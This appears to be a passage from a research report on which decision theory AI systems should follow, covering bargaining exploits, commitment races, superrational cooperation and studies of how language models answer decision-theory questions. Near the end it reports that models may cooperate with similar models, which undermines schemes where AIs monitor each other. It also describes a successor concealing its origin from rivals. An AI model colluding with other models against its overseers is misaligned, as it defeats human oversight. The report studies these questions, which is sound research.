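Wei Dai would also like an AI to work out decision theory for itself, but by a different method from Cohen's. He expects any theory that people devise to have flaws, perhaps in how an AI following it would negotiate or how quickly the AI would make commitments. He would rather have an AI use superhuman amounts of computation on philosophy, including finding and fixing such flaws, before it uses that much to follow any particular theory.

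The two AIs would respond differently to a good argument for FDT. Suppose the argument implies that the AI should cooperate with a copy of itself made before the cutoff. A CDT agent decides whether to follow this advice by considering the effects of doing so. It expects to lose 1 by cooperating, so it declines, however persuasive it finds the argument. Dai wants the AI to consider whether the argument is correct and, if it is, to change how it judges its options. Developers would have to let the AI's philosophical conclusions override the decision theory it started with, and Cohen's plan does not provide for this.

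Dai thinks bad philosophy by an AI is a serious risk. He is less worried that the AI would settle on CDT or Son-of-CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake, such as weakening its bargaining position by thinking too long before it commits. An AI therefore cannot safely postpone every question of decision theory until it has finished its philosophy, because it needs some rule for when to stop thinking and commit.

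In 2012, Yudkowsky objected to any plan in which an AI answers a philosophical question that its designers do not know how to answer. He considered this very unreliable, though not impossible in principle. In his view, philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows what procedure would produce the right answer. If people had the procedure, they could probably find the answer themselves with little computing power. He compared the plan to a program that supposedly needs a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will. Dai has argued the opposite.

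Yudkowsky's objection is strongest when designers have to write out the procedure. An AI might instead learn to do philosophy from human examples. Its designers would then have to judge whether it had learned to do philosophy well, though humans have not settled Newcomb's problem in more than fifty years. Cohen's CDT agent can compare programs by their effects without philosophical judgment, but only because its developers have already decided that causal effects are what count.

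## What critics say a causal agent's descendants would lose

Critics of Cohen's plan expect a CDT agent's descendants to suffer two permanent losses. LDT agents could take nearly all the gains from any deal with the descendants. The descendants would also miss out on cooperating with agents elsewhere in the universe that reason as they do but that they can never affect.

### Dividing ten dollars

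In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 between itself and a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if it refuses, both get nothing. When the game is played only once, a CDT responder accepts a single cent because one cent is more than nothing, so a proposer that knows this keeps $9.99.

An LDT responder can get almost all the money. Suppose it predictably refuses any offer below $9.99, and a CDT proposer knows this. The proposer treats the responder's policy as fixed, so it offers $9.99 and keeps one cent, because a lower offer would leave it with nothing. The LDT agent refuses lower offers because it looks for the policy with the best result, and a CDT proposer gives in to any policy that leaves it something.

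The size of the loss depends on how sure the proposer is about the responder. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes the extreme demand as working when the proposer knows for certain that it faces an LDT agent, and the LDT agent knows this. Suppose instead that the proposer assigns probability p to the responder refusing anything below $t, and thinks it will otherwise accept one cent. Meeting the demand is better than offering one cent when

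10 − t > (1 − p) × 9.99

The responder can get about $9 if p is 0.9, but only about $5 if p is 0.5. A demand of $9.99 succeeds only if p is above 0.999.

The ultimatum game models any deal between one buyer and one seller. In an example from Arbital, a used car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only person who wants it, so any price in between benefits both. An LDT seller who predictably refused any offer below $7,999 would leave a CDT buyer with a gain of $1.

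The same tactic works in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of unknown length. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who always cooperate each get 6 over three rounds. An LDT agent could announce that it will cooperate in only two rounds out of three, and that it will defect forever if the other player ever defects. If a CDT agent always cooperates in response, it gets 4 over three rounds and the LDT agent gets 7. The CDT agent accepts these terms because it would get only 3 if both always defected.

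### Why the parent does not build a tougher successor

Cohen asked whether a CDT agent could replace itself with something unexploitable before any LDT agent existed. Yudkowsky answered that it could not, because the CDT agent would predict that an LDT agent would ignore the attempt and keep refusing offers below $9.99, so it would see no point in trying.

To see why, suppose the rival will work out from the parent's original code which successor the parent builds, and will set its demand accordingly. Let m be the parent's probability that the rival will demand $9.99, and assume that it will otherwise settle for $5. The parent compares two successors, one that never gives away more than $5 and one that gives whatever the rival demands:

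- Firm: (1 − m) × $5
- Yielding: (1 − m) × $5 + m × $0.01

The parent uses the same m for both because installing a program has no effect on its old code. Yielding looks better whenever m is above zero, so the parent builds a yielding successor. The rival foresees this and demands $9.99. An agent that counted the logical connection would expect the rival to demand $5 from a firm successor, so it would build a firm one. By this agent's standard, the parent makes the same mistake in retro-blackmail, where it declines a patch that would have protected it.

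A rival that responded to the successor's own program would get a different result. The parent would then see that installing a firm successor causes a lower demand, and it would install one. So the rival does better to ignore the successor's firmness, but only if the parent foresees that it will. A parent that fails to foresee this builds a firm successor, and the rival gets nothing by insisting. If f is the probability that the parent foresees the rival's policy, insisting on $9.99 is better than settling for $5 when

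f × $9.99 > $5

or when f is just above one half. The exploit therefore requires transparency in both directions. The rival must know the parent's code well enough to predict its choice of successor, and the parent must be able to predict the rival, perhaps years before anyone builds it.

Developers who accept CDT have a reason to prevent this loss by installing a firm program, since they choose the original code. But if the rival based its demand on what it knew about the developers' reasoning, the developers would be in the same position as the parent.

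### Who counts as offspring

Cohen objects that the LDT agent has no workable way to tell which agents are a CDT agent's offspring. Anything an agent does can cause other agents to exist, anywhere and at any later time. He considers three definitions:

- Offspring could be all agents that come into existence after some CDT agent. People who follow CDT have already lived, so the rival would have to bully everyone.
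- Offspring could be only those later agents whose goals resemble the CDT agent's. Since some of those people had ordinary human goals, nobody could now build an AI with human goals that escaped.
- Offspring could be the agents that a CDT agent made on purpose, the agents that those made on purpose, and so on. An AI would then count if one of its engineers followed CDT, or had once done so, or had parents who did.

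Under any of these definitions, an FDT system would probably get the same treatment as a CDT system, so developers would gain nothing by avoiding CDT. If some agent with the right goals would be safe from bullying, a CDT agent that could build it would do so. Cohen concludes that the rival must bully either everyone or no one, and he doubts that competent agents bully everyone.

Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a definite algorithm, and that taking its money is as easy as taking a CDT agent's. This suggests that a rival could recognize the program without knowing what built it. But if the rival responded only to the program, the CDT parent would have a causal reason to build a different one, so his reply doesn't settle the matter.

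Critics could instead give up the idea of offspring. For each agent it meets, the rival could ask whether the person or program that designed it would have made it yield on foreseeing the demand. An engineer who would have installed FDT regardless does not respond to the threat, and neither does one who never thought about the rival, whatever her ancestors believed, so the rival gains nothing by threatening either engineer's AI. This test singles out CDT designers that foresaw the rival, which answers Cohen's dilemma in principle, but the rival would have to know how someone came to choose each program, and that is much harder to learn than what the program does.

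Cohen also argues that bullying an agent because of who built it makes the problem unfair by functional decision theorists' own definition. Suppose two successors behave identically, but one had a CDT parent and the other had an FDT designer. If the rival demands $9.99 from the first and $5 from the second, their behavior doesn't explain the difference. A critic can answer that the dilemma began earlier, when the parent chose what to build, and that the rival is responding to that choice. Cohen gives his argument little weight because he doubts that researchers should ignore unfair problems.

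### Hiding a successor's origin

Linda Linsefors, who took part in the same discussion, asked how the LDT agent would learn the successor's history. A successor could pretend that it had always followed something like LDT, or leave its rivals unsure. A CDT agent would have reason to adopt this plan, because concealment causally changes what rivals believe. She thinks the right self-modifications would stop rivals from exploiting the successor.

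A CDT agent's descendant may not need complete secrecy. Suppose the rival cannot tell the agents in a group apart. All of them would offer $5, but a share h would give in to a demand for $9.99 and the rest would refuse. Demanding $9.99 earns the rival h × $9.99 on average, so it prefers to accept $5 unless more than half the group would give in. The descendant is therefore safe from this rival if the group includes enough agents that would refuse.

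Blending in could be difficult for the first very powerful AI. Its developers may have published papers about its design, and many people would know who built it. A rival could also ask for proof of origin and treat a refusal as a sign of CDT ancestry. Linsefors's reply works best for a successor that meets strangers long after its creation, once the records are gone or impossible to check.

### Commitment races

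An agent that follows LDT may also get a bad bargain. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Kokotajlo (2019) worries, as does Dai, that agents will rush to commit themselves before they have thought enough. He calls an agent "consequentialist" if it considers only the expected consequences of its acts, and not how its options came about. Such agents are "bullies", because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms.

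An agent commits "first" if it does so before working out what its rival will do. The rival's commitment then cannot sway it, even if the rival made that commitment a century earlier. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once.

In his main example, two AIs, A and B, each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. B thinks nobody should demand more than their share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. A uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have received. Suppose they are dividing $10 and B has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives each $5, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A $6.67 and B $3.33. If A demands $6.67 and B demands $5, each sees the other as a bully, and their commitments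 lead to a fight that neither wanted.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might handle this worse than people do. An AI can make a drastic and credible commitment just by altering its code. Its victims may find it hard to retaliate, and it may be less restrained by concern for its reputation. He thinks the stakes justify much more work on the problem, though he is not certain that it is serious.

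Yudkowsky thinks sensible agents can avoid such races by giving in only some of the time. If someone demands $6 and the agent considers $5 fair, it agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then averages slightly less than $5 and gains nothing by being greedy. For a demand of $9.99, the probability would be about one half. Arbital describes a similar rule for responders, under which an offer of q dollars, where q is below 5, succeeds with probability

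(5 / (10 − q))^1.01

A responder accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer averages $4.98 and the responder $3.32. Two agents whose ideas of fairness differ by a cent would almost always reach a deal. Arbital concedes that nobody has proved LDT leads to a unique solution, and that it may be impossible to derive what is "fair" from first principles.

This rule deters only agents that adjust to it. A rival that has already committed to demanding $9.99, because it expected most others to yield, will keep demanding it. About half of its encounters with an agent following the rule will end with both getting nothing. Kokotajlo expects truly rational agents to cope with these cases but is less sure that the AIs people actually build will. Dai doubts that a good solution exists even in theory, and Yudkowsky admits that he can list properties a solution should have but cannot derive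 one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that an AI should avoid simulating its rivals until it has committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

Commitment races make it harder to say how much a CDT agent's descendants would lose by yielding. Suppose that standing firm either secures $5 or leads to a fight that costs $100. If w is the probability of avoiding the fight, an agent that stands firm does better than one that accepts a cent only when

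w × $5 − (1 − w) × $100 > $0.01

which requires w to be above about 95%. Son-of-CDT does not escape these races, though. Its parent has a causal reason to make it firm, and to do so early, whenever it expects rivals to respond to the successor itself.

### Cooperating with agents beyond reach

The other alleged loss requires no hostile rival and no knowledge of anyone's source code. The argument for it starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. In a version from Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), 20 people who think alike each choose in private whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other players $2, while defecting gives the defector $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects.

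A CDT agent defects because its choice has no effect on the other 19. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about theirs cooperates if it expects at least three more cooperators when it cooperates than when it defects. On average, each of the others would have to be about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate if the agent does. Hofstadter called cooperation for this reason *superrationality*. When he tried a similar game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected.

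Oesterheld doubts that superrationality matters much between people on Earth, because they are few and usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. But several leading theories in cosmology imply that the universe is infinite, or at least large enough to contain a vast number of civilizations that can never exchange a signal. If one agent's decision to cooperate raises the probability that each of a billion similar agents cooperates by one percentage point, that agent can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

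An agent can benefit distant agents only by doing things in its own region that they value. Oesterheld imagines an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can produce either 1 more unit of value by its own standard or 100 units by the standard of agents elsewhere, who also care about art, science and happy lives. One of those agents may live in a world that has plenty of art but also misery it could easily relieve. If the two agents reason alike, each can take its own generosity as evidence that the other is generous too.

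In general, let b_own be the value an agent could produce for itself, and let b_other be the value it could instead produce for each of k randomly chosen agents in the group. If all their decisions match, generosity is better when

k × b_other > b_own

If generosity raises each other agent's probability of being generous by only c, the left side becomes roughly c × k × b_other. In the example, with k at 1, a correlation of 1% is just enough to break even. The formula does not include the total number of agents, because a larger group contains more helpers but also more agents for them to help. The size of the universe matters when one act can satisfy many distant agents at once, for example because a million of them value the same thing.

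The argument depends on other agents reasoning about such choices much as the deciding agent does, but having somewhat different goals, since agents with identical goals have nothing to trade. They must also care about places they will never see and have some idea of what others value. Oesterheld argues that similar reasoning and different goals can easily go together, because agents with almost any values could use the same decision theory. He admits that there is no agreed method for working out how strongly such agents' decisions are correlated.

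### Why every descendant ignores the correlation

A CDT agent expects to lose b_own by being generous and to gain nothing. It reaches the same conclusion when it chooses a successor, because its rewrite will not change how any distant agent behaves. Oesterheld points out that a CDT agent's precommitments therefore do not extend to agents whose resemblance to it does not come from its future self. The resemblance may instead come from the nature of reasoning or from similar evolutionary histories, which predate the cutoff. The successor has no reason to cooperate even with a civilization that arises a million years later, if the rewrite did not affect it. Each descendant keeps the original cutoff, so none will ever have a reason to cooperate with such agents.

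Oesterheld notes one partial exception. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches, each with its own version of the agent. Versions that split off after the rewrite inherit the new program, so a CDT parent has a causal reason to make them cooperate with one another. That reason would not extend to cooperation with aliens or other agents with a separate origin. Versions that split recently would also have little to trade, since they mostly share the same goals.

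Developers would not need to decide in advance how an AI with the right decision theory should treat distant agents. Oesterheld would rather have the AI work out the terms of cooperation itself, since it could correct human mistakes and stop cooperating if it concluded that no such agents exist. He therefore thinks research on giving AI systems a suitable decision theory may be unusually valuable. An AI that starts with CDT can learn everything about distant civilizations and still see no reason to cooperate with them.

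### The Evidentialist's Wager

In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder, Oesterheld and colleagues (2021) argue that an altruist who is unsure between CDT and EDT should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be true. If they are right, developers can't ignore these criticisms just because they think CDT is probably correct.

Their example replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure for a fatal disease. The transparent box holds one dose, and the opaque box holds ten if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. By EDT's calculation, taking only the opaque box saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives. By CDT's calculation, taking both saves exactly one more life than taking only the opaque box.

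The wager assumes that the agent should multiply what is at stake on each theory by her probability that the theory is right. She then takes one box if her probability for EDT is above about 10%. Now add a million distant agents who face the same choice, each 1% more likely to take one box if she does. Her choice is evidence that 10,000 more of them take one box, each saving 8.8 more lives. The stakes are now:

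- EDT: 8.8 + 10,000 × 8.8, or about 88,000 lives
- CDT: 1 life

Once the distant agents are counted, a probability for EDT of about 1 in 88,000 is enough to favor the act EDT recommends. The distant agents do not change the stakes for CDT, because the agent making the choice cannot affect what they do. MacAskill and colleagues say the argument works equally well for someone unsure between CDT and FDT.

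The agent must care about lives wherever they are, which an altruist does but a person who wants money for herself does not. She must also accept hedging between theories. MacAskill and colleagues support hedging with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty. Under CDT the options are equally good, while under EDT taking one box is much better. Someone 90% confident in CDT would lose nothing by taking one box if CDT is correct, and it seems clear that she should take it. They also imagine that an agent facing the choice about the cure could pay $5 to read a book that proves which theory is correct. If she ought simply to follow the correct theory, she should not buy the book, since under either theory it is better to save the $5 and choose at once, but choosing without reading it seems reckless when lives are at stake.

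One objection is that EDT deserves no probability. *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer, we should not give it any credence* uses evidential blackmail as its example, because an EDT agent pays a researcher who can do nothing to help it. A commenter replied that rejecting any theory that clearly fails one problem might rule out every theory, unless only fair problems count. The objection doesn't apply to FDT, since an FDT agent refuses to pay.

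Readers might also be suspicious of multiplying small probabilities by huge payoffs. Oesterheld answers that weak correlations with many agents are unlike a lottery ticket, because if each of a billion agents has a small and mostly independent chance of responding, some almost certainly will. This defends relying on the 1% correlation, but not on a tiny probability that EDT is correct. If EDT is wrong, it is wrong about all the distant agents at once, so a developer who gives it one chance in 88,000 is still betting on something very unlikely. If the universe is infinite, she also needs a way to compare infinite totals.

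### Cohen's answer

Cohen accepts that a CDT agent would not improve places it cannot causally affect, except by accident. He denies that this is a loss, because he thinks nothing anyone does can improve those places. He argues that nobody can change mathematics, which is also his reason for defecting against his own twin. He would be reluctant to spend even 0.1% of AI safety resources on finding out whether he is wrong.

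Cohen calls these places hypothetical worlds, which makes the proposal sound stranger than it is. Oesterheld's argument needs only an ordinary universe that extends far beyond what anyone can see. But Cohen's central point does not depend on that description, because a distant civilization can be real and still do exactly what it would have done anyway. His critic replied that causal counterfactuals are no more real than logical ones, because physics leaves only one act that the agent actually performs. Cohen answered that different acts would at least change the physical world, whereas mathematics stays the same whatever anyone does.

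He also proposed that we first avoid destroying the world and then consider how to benefit places beyond reach. The critic agreed that avoiding catastrophe comes first but saw no reason to think that a CDT agent would do this better than an FDT agent. Postponing the question also works only if people keep the power to change the agent's descendants, because once a CDT agent has replaced itself and secured its position, its descendants will see nothing to gain by reopening the question.

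## Which decision theory trained AI systems follow

Developers rarely write a decision rule into a modern AI system. They train it by rewarding good results, so how it makes decisions depends on what the rewards reinforce. But Cohen's proposal to build a CDT agent, like the alternatives his critics prefer, depends on developers being able to choose an AI's decision theory.

### What rewarding success teaches

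Suppose a program faces Newcomb's problem thousands of times. It keeps a running average of the payoff from each choice and gradually shifts toward the choice with the higher average, while still trying the other occasionally. This is a simple form of *reinforcement learning*. If a predictor foresees each individual choice with 99% accuracy, the program averages $990,000 in the rounds where it takes one box and $11,000 in the rounds where it takes both, so it learns to take one box. An EDT agent would calculate the same amounts. The program's averages record how much money came with each choice, not whether the choice caused the money to be there.

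In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) applied unmodified learning algorithms to Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The algorithms reached what Meyer et al. call the maximum expected utility solution, which in the usual presentation of Newcomb's problem means taking one box.

The program learns something different if the predictor knows only how likely it is to take one box. A program can let random numbers decide, and someone who reads its code may learn the probabilities without learning which choice will come up. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, consider this version more realistic for AI. In their example, the transparent box is worth 5 and a full opaque box is worth 10. If the program takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills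 the opaque box with probability p, and the average rewards are:

- One-boxing: 10p
- Two-boxing: 10p + 5

Two-boxing yields 5 more at every value of p, so the program shifts toward it. As p falls, the predictor fills the box less often, and the program ends up with 5 per round instead of the 10 it would have received by always taking one box. For any given p, the program's random choice in a round is unrelated to what is in the box, so the averages measure only what each act causes, as in a randomized trial.

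Bell and colleagues give a similar example about driving. A company could have a self-driving car choose at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving probably does better in the trial. But once such cars are common and people know they drive carefully, other drivers cut them off, and careful driving takes longer than the trial suggested.

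Their main theorem covers *value-based* learners, which estimate the value of each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. If such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, every act the policy uses must be the best one available to an agent that follows that policy. This condition is close to Jeffrey's ratification test, and in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem only two-boxing meets it. If the learner plays against a twin that draws its own random numbers from the same policy, the policies that meet the condition are the *Nash equilibria*, in which neither player could gain by changing its choice alone. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Developers could therefore train a system purely for results and get one that behaves like a CDT agent.

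However, a learner that stops trying alternatives too early can keep one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing pays more. Other learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only policy that passes is to choose each city with probability one half. A learner that nearly always picks the act with the highest estimated value cannot follow this policy, so it keeps switching which city it favors.

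A learner can also estimate the value of whole policies. In the example with rewards of 5 and 10, it would find that always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5, so it would take one. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners usually converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. They consider it an open question whether learning this way is practical.

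*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a small agent that compares policies. The agent is based on *infra-Bayesianism*, a framework for agents whose models of the world are incomplete. It can consider several possible worlds without assigning them probabilities, and it picks the policy with the best result in the worst of them. In a Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10, it took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, the same threshold as for an EDT agent.

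However, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Their result confirms that comparing policies leads to one-boxing, but not that training produces agents that compare policies. The agent did learn in another experiment, but that one had no predictor. The more rewarding of two options was usually a trap, and the agent incurred the catastrophic penalty in 4% of runs, against 65% for an ordinary Bayesian agent that started out wrongly confident of being safe.

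When an overseer rewards an agent by judging its acts, both the agent's decision theory and the overseer's can guide what the agent does, as Oesterheld (2019) points out in *Approval-directed agency*. Suppose an overseer scores a choice in Newcomb's problem before anyone opens the opaque box. If she calculates as a causal decision theorist, she scores taking both boxes $1,000 higher than taking only the opaque one, whatever she believes about its contents. An agent that wants a high score will take both, even if it follows EDT. If she waits and rewards the agent for the money it receives, an EDT agent will take only the opaque box.

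### What language models answer

Large language models first learn to predict human writing, which includes arguments for both sides of Newcomb's problem. A model that recommends taking one box may therefore be repeating a popular answer, or it may have misunderstood the question. In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published test questions that help separate a model's understanding from its preferences.

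The dataset, now called DTBench, contains 537 multiple-choice questions, according to the research organization Epoch AI. Of these, 407 are *capability* questions, which have correct answers, such as what a CDT agent would do in a given situation. The other 130 are *attitude* questions, which have no agreed answer, such as whether to take one box. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions himself, which makes it less likely that models have memorized the answers. Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right.

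The 2024 paper found that models with higher scores on its capability questions or on general tests were more likely to take one box. The capability questions are now easy for the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly. The link between capability and attitudes has persisted. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which also found that more capable models had attitudes more favorable to EDT.

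This trend is evidence against the idea that more capable models naturally become causal decision theorists, but it doesn't show that they become evidential ones. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the system card, Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT when asked directly. In the discussion of the review, researchers who worked on the dataset explained that EDT and FDT agree on all but a few of its questions, which involve cases such as Parfit's hitchhiker or counterfactual mugging, so the trend fits either theory.

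The researchers also examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not consistently give the EDT answer. After they set aside questions that also test something else, 17 remained. EDT and FDT agree on 13 of these, so most of the model's departures from EDT were not evidence that it follows FDT. In one of the 13, a disguised smoking lesion problem, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking, which neither FDT nor EDT with the tickle defense recommends.

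An informal test from early 2026 also suggests that a model's answers may not come from a single theory. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) reports that seven leading models all chose one box in the standard Newcomb problem. When the tester reduced the million-dollar prize to $1,001, the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek calculated that with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing was worth about $990 and two-boxing about $1,010. xAI's Grok reached the same figures but still chose one box.

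At that accuracy, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes, so none of them explains Grok's choice, which the post describes as more principled. Nearly all the models also chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and the post concludes that they seem closest to FDT, but EDT with the tickle defense would give the same pair of answers. The results come from a few conversations with each model, and the post acknowledges that the wording of the questions may have influenced them.

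### Whether models cooperate with similar models

In their August 2026 study, Kundu and colleagues tested how models play games when they know how similar the other player is. Nine models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma after reading that their similarity to the other player was 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The researchers sampled each decision ten times. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With similarity scores, the models behaved as follows:

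| Model | Response to higher similarity scores |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0% and cooperated fully from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then less, falling to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both moves at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |

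The six models in the top row behaved roughly as an EDT agent would. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, an EDT agent that treats the score as the probability of a matching choice cooperates when the score is above 75%. The models more often assumed that a player who did not match them would defect. Under that assumption, cooperating is worth 2s, where s is the score, and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when the score is above 50%.

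The models' written reasoning also suggests that they were not cooperating out of kindness. Kundu and colleagues had another language model check this reasoning for 17 justifications. Maximizing one's own payoff was important for every model, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. As the similarity between players rose, Hofstadter's argument that similar reasoners should cooperate became more common, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not influence, and so defected even at 100% similarity, as a CDT agent would.

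But an EDT agent should respond to similarity only when it is evidence about the other player's move. In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models they tested this way, only DeepSeek and Gemma identified such scores as noise. When the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated in about 25% of cases and Gemma in about 67%.

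Small changes in the description also affected how often models cooperated. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Claude Haiku cooperated less at the highest scores, but this drop disappeared when the description named a test as the source of the score. Some models cooperated much less when the score measured differences instead of similarities.

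The researchers also calculated real scores by comparing five models' answers on existing tests, and had the models play each other. Mutual defection had a payoff of 1 and mutual cooperation a payoff of 2. The models' average payoff was 1.73 when the scores came from questions about moral choices, but 1.02 when they came from a difficult exam of expert knowledge. The models' exam answers differed so much that they almost always defected.

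Developers who want AI systems to police each other therefore can't count on them to defect, because the same models might collude if they learned that they were similar, or even if someone gave them a meaningless score. Cooperation isn't reliable either, since GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score.

### From choices to successors

These measurements are weak evidence of what successor a system would build. A model's answers to puzzles and its moves in a game do not reveal a stable decision rule if they change with the wording. Also, EDT and FDT agents agree on most of the dataset's questions but would sometimes build different successors.

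One question in DTBench is closely related to the subject of this report. In it, an AI assistant is helping a programmer called Alice build an AI agent, and notices that her program will make the agent behave more like a causal decision theorist than an evidential one. The model has to say whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" in all four runs. The researchers count this as the CDT answer but set the question aside when interpreting the model's attitudes, because the answer also depends on what an assistant owes its user. The model also didn't have to say which kind of agent it would build itself.

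A more direct test would ask a model to write instructions for a new agent that is about to face Newcomb's problem, with the goal of maximizing the agent's winnings. In some trials the predictor would examine the new agent, and in others she would already have made her prediction by examining only the model. As with the human designers discussed earlier, only a model that reasoned causally would write different agents for the two cases. To distinguish EDT from FDT, the experimenter could first show the model that the opaque box is full. Only an FDT model would then still write a one-boxer.
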